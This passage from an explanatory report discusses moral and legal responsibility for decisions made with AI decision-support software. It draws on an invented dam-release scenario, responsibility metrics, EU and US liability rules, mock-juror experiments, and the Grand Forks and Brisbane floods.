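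Often the difficulty is that many people share responsibility, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The handbook chapter cites the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. One man had left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had fitted no warning lights for the captain. Working out each person's share of responsibility was difficult, but clearly someone was responsible. The outdated map is another such case. For decision-support systems, a true gap in responsibility seems likely only when neither the developer nor the organisation had reason to consider that kind of harm.

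### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, in which people blame somebody who had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the operators, misled by their other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage overlooked the designers of the control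 room and the managers who had kept the reactor running for weeks with a troublesome pipe.

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

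Case studies can't show how often this happens, and Elish includes one in which it didn't. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to six known accidents with massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first, when months of investigation had already identified the cause. In the first days after a flood, by contrast, the operator's name may be the only one reporters have, so the organisation shouldn't announce a cause before the investigator has worked through the tally and the calculation.

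### Tracking and tracing

Both problems arise when the person who answers for a system doesn't really control it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to prevent this at the design stage. It argues that a person's presence is not enough for control, even if that person's action makes a difference, and sets two further conditions.

Tracking requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant facts or human reasons change. A clear example of failure is an image classifier that was very good at telling wolves from huskies, but which researchers found relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Flood software would have the same defect if it recommended early releases because it was January rather than because of the rain forecast, and a good record over several wet winters could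 hide the defect.

Tracing requires a link from the outcome to at least one person, involved in the system's design or use, who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for its effects. That person's decision may have come much earlier. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering when they crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Pilots should check in advance whether an aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. They rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check, so responsibility for a problem the pilot could not have discovered may trace back to those people. A dam operator with no real choice at 17:11 might still be responsible for having accepted the software in October, but only if the developer had given the operator a fair chance to learn its limits.

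The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. Software that removes 38 schedules to protect the summer's water supply may respond perfectly to the water agency's reasons but not to the town's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can disagree about whose reasons count, and that a system under full human control may still serve bad goals. Their conditions also don't show how to divide blame among several people. They are most useful before a system goes into service, when an organisation that can't name anyone who meets the tracing condition can still train someone or delay deployment.

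### Judging a decision by its result

By the time an investigator asks whether the operator could have known better, everyone involved knows about the 5.2 m. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested how much such knowledge matters. In five studies, they gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their results. In one case, a 55-year-old man has heart trouble. An operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. The physician decides to operate, and the man recovers in one version and dies in another.

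The participants knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the result. They still rated the physician's thinking as better when the patient lived. In other studies, participants considered the decision-maker more competent, or were more willing to let that person decide for them, after a good result. With gambles, they also gave better ratings when the option the gambler had turned down would have done badly. Participants who were asked said that results shouldn't affect their ratings, so telling investigators to ignore the flood is unlikely to be enough.

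The argument for judging a decision by what was known at the time is consistency. Suppose two operators see identical screens on different nights and approve the same schedule for the same reasons. One river peaks at 4.6 m and the other at 5.2 m. Either both approvals were careless or neither was. An organisation that disciplines only the second operator is punishing bad luck, and if the approvals were careless, it leaves the first operator free to repeat the mistake. It also teaches operators to choose the action that is easiest to defend afterwards, which may not be the safest for the town.

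One remedy is to give the reviewer the decision record only up to 17:11, without the outcome. The reviewer may still guess that something went wrong, so the organisation should mix in records from nights that went well. If the reviewer criticises the decisions on those nights just as often, the problem lies in how everyone makes decisions rather than in how this operator made them.

### Hiding behind procedure

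An obvious objection to this standard is that an organisation judged only by what it knew benefits from knowing little. It can write a procedure, require the operator to follow it, and describe every flood as an unlucky result of a sound process. Elish gives an example from aviation of how a rule can assign blame before an accident happens. Under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Research shows that people handle such sudden handovers badly, but no certificate covers how the pilot and the software work together. When an accident arises from that interaction, the software has met its standard, so only the pilot can be found to have failed.

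The objection is strong against judging people by whether they followed the procedure, but weaker against judging them by what they knew or should have known. Not knowing about 14 misses doesn't excuse an organisation that never counted them, because counting them was its job. Somebody also chose the procedure, and investigators can ask what that person knew when they adopted it and each time they renewed it.

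Results matter much more in judging the organisation's decision to keep using the software than in judging the operator's approval of Schedule A, because 14 misses in 50 are much stronger evidence than one flood. Taking those misses into account is not outcome bias, since the managers could have seen most of them before the night of the flood. The organisation could also agree in advance to pay for flood damage regardless of fault, so that it could not avoid paying by showing that it had followed the procedure.

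The objection still partly holds, because a poor procedure can look like bad luck while a dam's record is short. Outsiders then have to rely on other evidence, such as the age of the river map or whether operators ever had time to check a proposal.

### Two ways to put a number on responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for anything that helped to cause an outcome:

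1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one alone. Suppose three engineers vote on Schedule A, which needs two votes to pass. If it passes by two to one, either supporter could have stopped it by voting differently, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. If it passes by three to nothing, one other vote would have to change before any one engineer could stop it, so k is 1 and each engineer's degree is 1/2.

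These degrees of responsibility needn't add up to 1. If either a correct map or a different decision by the operator would alone have kept the cellars dry, then the map and the approval each have a degree of 1. Finding the operator fully responsible in this sense doesn't reduce the responsibility of whoever left the old map in place. An inquiry that divides up a fixed amount of blame will miss this.

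Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as a person's expected degree of responsibility, given their beliefs before acting. Schedule A led to a peak above 5 m in two of the 61 runs. Suppose the manual's release would have kept the river below 5 m in both. If the operator gave each run the same probability, the degree of blame for a flooded road is 2/61, or about 0.03, even though the degree of responsibility after the flood is 1. An investigator can repeat the calculation with the beliefs the operator should have had. If a correct map would have shown 12 such runs, the figure rises to about 0.20. The measure doesn't include whether the risk was worth taking. A 3% chance of flooding a road may be reasonable if every other schedule endangers the dam.

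Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*, measure how much a person contributes to what a person and a machine do together. They use entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that an observer can predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. For an operator who chooses with the help of software, the human share is:

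H(choice | software's output) / H(choice)

The numerator is how unpredictable the operator's choice is to someone who knows the software's recommendation. Suppose the software recommends an early release on half the nights and a late one on the rest.

| What the operator does | Bits left once the recommendation is known | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the recommendation | 0 | 0% |
| Departs from 10% of each kind of recommendation | 0.47 | 47% |
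| Chooses early or late equally often, whatever the software recommends | 1 | 100% |

The 0.47 comes from −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9. The share rises quickly because even occasional overrides make the operator's choices much less predictable.

This formula gives the same 0% to an operator who studies every proposal and agrees with each one as to an operator who never reads them, and it gives 100% to one who tosses a coin. The share therefore measures influence rather than care, and because it is an average over many decisions, it can't settle who was at fault on one night. It is more useful for assessing the operator's job than for assigning blame. If the operator's share is close to zero after several hundred proposals, the organisation should find out whether the software is very good or the operators have no practical way to disagree. In either case, it would be odd to name the operator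 as the person controlling the releases.

### Six options, four, two or one

Software can also reduce a person's influence by withholding options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects people's choices and their sense of responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten short video flights. In each flight the drone ran into difficulty, such as bad weather, and the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, all six were available, or only four, two or one, because an AI had greyed out the others as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

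| Compared with people who had more options | People with one option |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions in the first nine flights | More |
| Time to decide | Shorter |
| Felt responsibility for a crash | Lower |
| Sense of having caused the outcome | Weaker |
| Sense of having understood the situation | Weaker |

Reducing the options from six to four or two did not significantly change accuracy or how responsible people felt. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, and people may have avoided those anyway. Safety improved only in the group that had no real choice left.

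That improvement also depended on the AI never being wrong in the first nine flights. If it had picked a wrong action, people with only one option could not have corrected it, just as doctors cannot choose the right diagnosis from a set that omits it. The main text reports statistical tests rather than crash rates, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was. The participants were not trained drone operators, and the crashes they saw were in videos and harmed nobody.

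The paper is inconsistent about whether people shifted responsibility to the AI. Its abstract reports no difference between the groups, but its results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups.

Everyone could reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this is because doing nothing could not save the drone, so rejection was not a real choice. They also warn that designers might add such pseudo-choices to make overseers feel responsible. At the dam, a developer could show Schedule A next to a schedule that would obviously flood the town, and the operator might feel that the decision was theirs. To judge whether it was, an investigator should go through the saved list of removed schedules and count those a sensible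 operator could have approved.

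## Legal duties, liability and how jurors judge

A family whose cellar flooded under Schedule A may sue for compensation. The court will mostly apply rules that predate AI. Negligence concerns how carefully people behaved, and strict product liability concerns whether a product was as safe as it should have been.

### Negligence

In American law, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise it, negligence generally has five elements. The right-hand column applies them to a claim about the operator's conduct.

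| Element | Question at the dam |
|---|---|
| Duty | Did the operator have to take care to protect people downstream? |
| Breach | Would a reasonably careful operator have acted differently? |
| Factual causation | Would the cellar then have stayed dry? |
| Legally sufficient connection | Was flooding a foreseeable result of this kind of carelessness? |
| Damage | What did the flood cost the family? |

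The family normally has to show that each element is more likely than not. There was about a 64% chance that the outdated river map caused the miss. Suppose there was also a 60% chance that a correct range would have led to a decision that kept the cellar dry. Each step meets the standard on its own, but the chance of both is 0.64 × 0.6, or 38%. Legal theorists call this the conjunction paradox, and a jury that considers the steps separately may still find for the family.

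The parties often dispute breach, which depends on the standard of care. American courts traditionally judged doctors by custom, meaning what other doctors normally do. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports that courts in some jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would do. Under the custom standard, doctors risk liability if they are among the first to follow new software, or if they ignore it once most of the profession uses it. After the 2011 flood in Brisbane, Australian courts had to decide what careful dam engineers would have done.

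Countries also differ in who decides liability. In the United States, a lay jury commonly chooses between experts hired by the two sides. German judges routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

An employer generally has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause at work, so the family would probably sue the deploying organisation rather than the engineer. The organisation may also have been negligent in its own right, such as by never counting the misses. Some public bodies have special protection. For example, a 1928 US statute largely shields the federal government from flood damage claims, which would be a serious obstacle for anyone suing the Army Corps over Lake Mendocino.

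### Strict product liability

Under strict product liability, the family has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Nguyen and colleagues quote a classic argument for this rule from Justice Traynor, who wrote in a 1944 California case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public.

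A system might be defective if its 90% ranges contain the actual outcome only 72% of the time, though a single miss is not a defect. It might also be defective if its screen shows yesterday's rain forecast as today's, or if its manual doesn't mention that the ranges are unreliable in unprecedented storms.

No American state has enacted strict liability specifically for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* reports little precedent for holding the companies behind language models liable for wrong medical advice, partly because many models carry disclaimers or tell people to consult a professional. Physicians generally remain responsible for the final decision, which puts them at risk of becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for the failures of a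 system they had limited control over.

### Four cases

Suppose software recommends a drug dose, and the physician accepts or rejects it.

| Physician's choice | Advice proves right | Advice proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Usually no harm, so no claim under either rule | Negligence if a careful physician would have noticed the error; product liability if a defect produced it |
| Rejects | Negligence if a careful physician would have followed the advice; usually no product claim, because the software worked | Usually no harm; if the physician's own dose also does harm, the court judges that choice |

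If a physician accepts wrong advice from the software, the patient may be able to sue the software's developer as well as the physician or hospital. If the physician rejects good advice, the patient can usually sue only the physician or hospital, unless the software gave people reason to ignore it, for example by raising too many false alarms.

Cases that end well rarely reach court, however careless the decision was. A physician who accepts every recommendation without reading it may go years without a claim if the software is good. Courts therefore see a very unrepresentative sample of how people use these systems.

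The table also assumes that somebody can tell whether the advice was right. Later scans may reveal a missed brain bleed. But if a dam operator rejects Schedule A, chooses Schedule B and the town floods, the parties will have to argue about a simulation of what A would have done.

### A warning and a promise

Schedule A's 90% serves as a warning, which helps the developer, who can point to the figure on the screen if someone complains about a single bad night. It weakens the position of a deploying organisation that had no plan for a miss, because the organisation can't easily call a miss unforeseeable. A disclaimer that "forecasts may be wrong" gives an organisation much less to plan with. Courts are generally reluctant to let a warning excuse a danger that the manufacturer could reasonably have removed.

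The 90% is also a claim about the product, and counting misses can test it. With 14 misses in 50, the developer would have to argue very bad luck, since a system with true 90% coverage would do that badly only about once in 3,500 such series. If the contract promised 90% coverage, the organisation could sue for breach. The family has no contract with the developer, but it could use the same tally as evidence that the software was less reliable than labelled.

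The wording of the claim matters. In the earlier example, ranges held for 95% of moderate storms and 45% of severe ones, or 90% overall. The developer's claim would be literally true, but an operator who saw "90%" during a severe storm could reasonably call it misleading.

Liability may encourage developers to use words such as "likely" instead of numbers, or to give very wide ranges. A buyer can prevent this by specifying in the contract how often the ranges must contain the actual outcome, how wide they may be on average, and which kinds of storm these terms apply to.

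### Product liability in the EU

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's product liability law of 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The old rules still apply to earlier products.

The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for damage to property used only for work. The family could therefore claim for its cellar, but a company whose warehouse flooded would have to rely on negligence or a contract.

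The family needs evidence that the developer has. Under Article 9, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Article 10 lets the court presume some of what the family would otherwise have to prove.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
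|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof remains excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

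The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. A river rising above the forecast range is also unlikely to count as an obvious malfunction, because this sometimes happens with sound systems too. The family would do better to ask for the record of earlier misses, although it may no longer exist if nobody kept it beyond the six months that the AI Act requires for logs.

A developer can't reduce what it owes the family by showing that the operator was also careless. If several businesses are liable under the Directive for the same damage, the family can recover the full amount from any of them, and the businesses can then divide the cost among themselves.

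Liability for the outdated map is harder to determine. A developer remains responsible for defects that arise because it failed to supply a necessary safety update. But according to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer should not be liable when the owner doesn't install an update that the manufacturer has supplied. The developer at the dam offered a new map in the spring, so the family might have a stronger negligence claim against the organisation than a product claim against the developer. The preamble also says that information is not a product, so a developer might argue that a forecast is only information. Courts will have to decide how to separate the software from its output.

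The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people suing for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Negligence claims against operators and deploying organisations therefore still depend on each country's law, and a family that sues the organisation that runs the dam instead of the developer doesn't get the Directive's presumptions.

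### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems before they do harm and doesn't set compensation. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
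- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. A developer can warn about it in the manual, but the deploying organisation controls many of its causes, such as a workload of 40 recommendations an hour.

The Act is much more specific about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. According to euaiact.com's *Article 14*, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

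Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation must also follow the instructions for use, manage its input data, monitor the system, report risks and incidents to the developer and the authorities, and tell people when a decision about them involved the system. An engineer who can reject Schedule A only with a manager's permission arguably lacks the required authority. The Act doesn't specify how long a review should take or how many options the screen should show.

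The EU postponed these duties in 2026. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as systems for credit assessment or critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product that already has EU safety rules, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

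The National Law Review warns organisations against treating the delay as a general pause. The new product liability rules will take effect about a year before the first of these duties. In the meantime, a claimant probably can't use a breach of Article 14 to trigger the presumption about mandatory safety rules, because the Article won't yet be mandatory.

### The American test for clinical software

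American law uses a clinician's ability to check a recommendation to decide which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under a provision that Congress added in 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
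3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads brain scans fails the first condition, even if it provides a good explanation of its output. A program that suggests a dose from a patient's records might pass if the physician can see which facts and guidelines it used. The fourth condition depends on what the developer intends and provides, so software can meet it even if physicians never look at the explanation.

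In 2022 guidance, the FDA treated a software-generated probability or risk score for a specific disease as more than a recommendation, which gave developers a reason to leave out a number that clinicians may need. Its revised guidance of January 2026 is more lenient. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

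The test determines only who has to satisfy a regulator, so an injured patient can still sue over software that the FDA doesn't regulate.

### How mock jurors judge a physician who follows AI

Few malpractice cases involving AI have produced verdicts, so researchers give people short invented cases, called vignettes, and ask them to judge. Participants usually read about a page alone, without hearing rival experts, seeing a lawyer question the physician, or arguing with other jurors. The vignette also states facts that lawyers might dispute for weeks at a real trial, such as whether the treatment caused the injury. Most claims settle before trial, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. The experiments are better at showing what makes people harsher or more lenient than at predicting how often a physician would lose.

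In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues gave participants a vignette about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted the hospital's AI about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

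Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023, and with physicians at four German university hospitals in 2023 and 2024. The physicians acted as court experts. The table shows average ratings.

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults, 2023 (1,358) | German physicians, 2023–24 (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
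| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

Physicians gave either a standard or an unusual dose, and those who rejected the AI's advice gave the dose it had not recommended. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose therefore isolates the effect of the AI's support. In 2020, that support raised the rating of the standard dose by 1.22 points (from 4.55 to 5.77) and the rating of the unusual dose by the same amount (from 3.87 to 5.09). Giving the standard dose rather than the unusual one added only 0.68 points. In the American data from 2023, the AI's support added 0.42 points and the standard dose added 0.29.

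In these results, a physician who rejected unusual AI advice and gave the standard dose was no safer from criticism than one who followed the advice. This doesn't support some legal scholars' prediction that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following such advice. The researchers call the two choices equivalent, but their test only ruled out differences of half a standard deviation or more. In the 2020 data, accepting the unusual advice had a small but statistically significant advantage.

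The 2023 study found the same pattern, but among Americans the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 0.71 points, down from 1.90 in the 2020 study. The two studies recruited people differently and worded the question differently, so the smaller gap doesn't show that Americans have become less impressed by AI. In both studies, many participants failed attention or comprehension checks. The 2023 analysis excluded nearly half of the American participants, while the 2020 results held with or without the exclusions.

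The German physicians were more lenient than the other groups and rated accepting the AI's advice about equally whether that advice was standard or unusual. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians also weighed both the AI's advice and standard care. The evidence is weaker than for the Americans because the statistical test for the combined pattern was not significant in this small group. The physicians also may not have been experienced court experts.

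### Error rates and a first look without AI

Claims over missed abnormalities on scans are more common than claims over unusual doses of cancer treatment. In an experiment published by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in June 2025, 1,334 American adults judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed.

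| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong, and the false discovery rate is the share of its alarms that are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the AI flags 45 of them along with 95 healthy people. Of its 860 all-clears, 5 are wrong, or 0.6%. Of its 140 alarms, 95 are false, or 68%. A juror who knows only that the AI raised an alarm may think the radiologist ignored something obvious, but if told that about two in three alarms are false, the juror may see an ordinary judgement that went wrong.

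Bernstein suggests that many people think of AI as magic, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. This doesn't fully explain the 33%, because in that case the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Jurors who knew the error rates could just as well have been stricter, reasoning that the radiologist should have checked more carefully. Perhaps participants took the AI's failure as a sign that the bleed was hard to see.

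Jurors might feel similar sympathy for an operator whose screen showed "90%" before a miss, since they would know the software was fallible. But no one has tested this with numerical ranges, and 14 misses in 50 could also lead jurors to ask why the operator trusted the range.

Bernstein's group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow matters in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result, 75% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it.

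The 53% is close to the share who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment without AI. Yet both radiologists saw and dismissed the AI's warning, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. In this story, the extra reading made the radiologist look more careful without making the patient safer. In practice, an independent first reading could catch some errors, though it takes time. A dam operator could record a rough estimate of the peak before opening the software's proposal, which would also give an investigator evidence that the operator had thought about the storm.

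The AI Act is meant to get overseers to resist automation bias, but in these results jurors seem to be harshest on people who disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with the AI, and that patients then experience anxiety and undergo unnecessary follow-up tests.

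### Fault that jurors assign to the machine

An AI system can't be a defendant or pay damages, so a jury has to divide fault among people and companies. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues examined how people reassign the blame they would otherwise have given to the AI. Each of 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree judged two of four invented cases, such as one in which a generative AI system deleted business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that offered the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI couldn't bear fault, and divided the fault again.

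Of the participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. These are one participant's figures for a case about a leaked manuscript:

| Party | First division | If the company took over the AI's share | Actual second division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Company | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | None | None |

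Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". By the standard in the third column, it occurred in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, or 73%. But the company isn't necessarily the right party to take the AI's whole share. If the three remaining parties should instead keep their original proportions, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27%. The true extent depends on which comparison is fairer, which is a moral and legal question.

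This shift in blame can cost the victim money. If the victim lost $100,000 and the law subtracts the victim's share of fault, a rise in that share from 10% to 25% costs the victim $15,000. Under contributory negligence, a stricter rule, a victim with any fault gets nothing. The victim can also receive less if blame moves to a user who has no money.

Joint and several liability addresses the second problem by letting the victim collect the full compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose it for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. One worry is that jurors might find a blameless rich company slightly at fault so that the victim gets paid. When participants learned about rules with fault thresholds, they changed their view of fault enough to cross the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among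 those who learned about rules without thresholds. Most who crossed and gave a reason offered a new argument about the facts and didn't mention the money. One participant made what they called "a small adjustment", lowering the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which was just enough to save the compensation.

In the experiment, the company that built the AI and the one that offered it count as a single party, because two businesses can divide the risk by contract. That division may matter more to a hospital or a dam operator than anything a jury decides, because a contract can leave the deploying organisation to pay for the developer's mistakes. From January 2027, Colorado law will divide fault between developers and deploying organisations in discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems have materially influenced, according to how much each party contributed.

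## Two floods in which forecasts, decisions and outcomes parted

Two real floods led to the kind of dispute that the invented dam's 5.2 m peak might cause. In 1997, the river at Grand Forks, North Dakota, rose well above the official forecast. After a flood in Brisbane in 2011, thousands of people claimed that dam engineers had released water too late. Neither case involved AI, but both left a public record of the forecasts and what happened.

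### Grand Forks: a forecast of 49 feet

For weeks, the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would peak at 49 feet (14.9 m). It peaked at 54 feet (16.5 m), and 50,000 people in Grand Forks and East Grand Forks had to leave their homes. According to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster*, some residents criticised the Weather Service for not giving an accurate warning.

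The forecast was about 10% too low. Whether such an error leads to disaster depends partly on how much margin people leave for it, and a town can't work out how much it needs from the 49-foot forecast alone. The table shows what that forecast could mean for a town with a 52-foot flood wall, using three different standard deviations for the forecast error. The wall height and standard deviations are invented, and the table assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

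| Standard deviation of the error | 90% range for the peak | Chance of a peak above the wall | Chance of 54 feet or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 feet | 45.7 to 52.3 feet | 7% | 0.6% |
| 3 feet | 44.1 to 53.9 feet | 16% | 5% |
| 4 feet | 42.4 to 55.6 feet | 23% | 11% |

In the middle row, the wall stands 3 feet above the forecast, but the river still has about a one in six chance of topping it. Officials who knew this might build higher or prepare an evacuation. Forecasters can estimate the standard deviation from their past errors.

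Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, finds that the forecasters communicated the uncertainty poorly and the decision-makers misunderstood it. Both groups held rigidly to the outcome they thought most likely and gave too little thought to the worst case. Todhunter recommends considering the worst case thoroughly before a flood. A 90% range alone wouldn't achieve this, because the worst case lies outside it. But a town can't decide how high to build its wall from a worst case alone, since people can always imagine a higher river. Officials need both an estimate of the chance that the river will top the wall and a plan for what to do if it does.

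How far forecasters are responsible for what others do with a forecast is also an ethical question. Pielke (1999) examined forecasts and responsibilities in this flood in *Who decides?*. Morss and Wahl (2007) applied a method from medical and business ethics to the case in *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction and decision making*. The issues they identify include responsibility for the use of forecasts and the conflict between wanting a certain forecast and risking a missed event. A single number is easier to act on than a range, but it hides the chance that the river will rise much higher.

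There is a good argument for dividing the responsibility. Forecasters are best placed to know how wrong their forecasts tend to be, while local officials know their defences and what a flood would cost. Forecasters therefore have to state the likely error, and officials have to ask for it if it is missing.

MPR News reports that the flood prompted the Weather Service to make big changes in its forecasting. Even with better forecasts, a town has to know how large the errors could be.

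### Brisbane: what the engineers had in front of them

Wivenhoe Dam holds back the Brisbane River upstream of the city, and Somerset Dam stands above it on a tributary. Both dams supply drinking water and reduce floods. These purposes conflict, because a full lake is best for water supply and an empty one for flood control. The engineers could control only part of the river, because about half of its catchment, including two large tributaries, lies below Wivenhoe. Water released from the dam takes about 16 hours to reach the Brisbane suburb of Moggill.

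Four engineers with three different employers ran the dams during the flood. Seqwater, the public body that owned the dams, employed Terry Malone and John Tibaldi. SunWater, a government-owned company, employed Robert Ayre, the senior engineer. The State of Queensland employed John Ruffini. They had three main aids:

- **A flood model.** It estimated how much water would reach the lakes. The engineers mainly ran it with rain that had already fallen.
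- **Rain forecasts.** The engineers had forecasts for one, four and eight days. The one-day forecast was the most accurate, but it was too short for planning releases from such a large catchment.
- **An operating manual.** It put the safety of the dams first, then protecting urban areas, then keeping rural bridges open, and finally ending the flood with full lakes. It treated 4,000 cubic metres a second at Moggill as the flow at which homes and businesses would start to flood.

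The engineers stopped releasing water on 2 January 2011 and resumed on the afternoon of 7 January. That day, Malone reported forecasts of 140 to 300 mm of rain over four days. On 9 January he wrote in an email that the rain predicted for the next three days could send 500 million to 1 billion cubic metres of water into Wivenhoe. The New South Wales Court of Appeal's judgment in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) gives no probability for either range.

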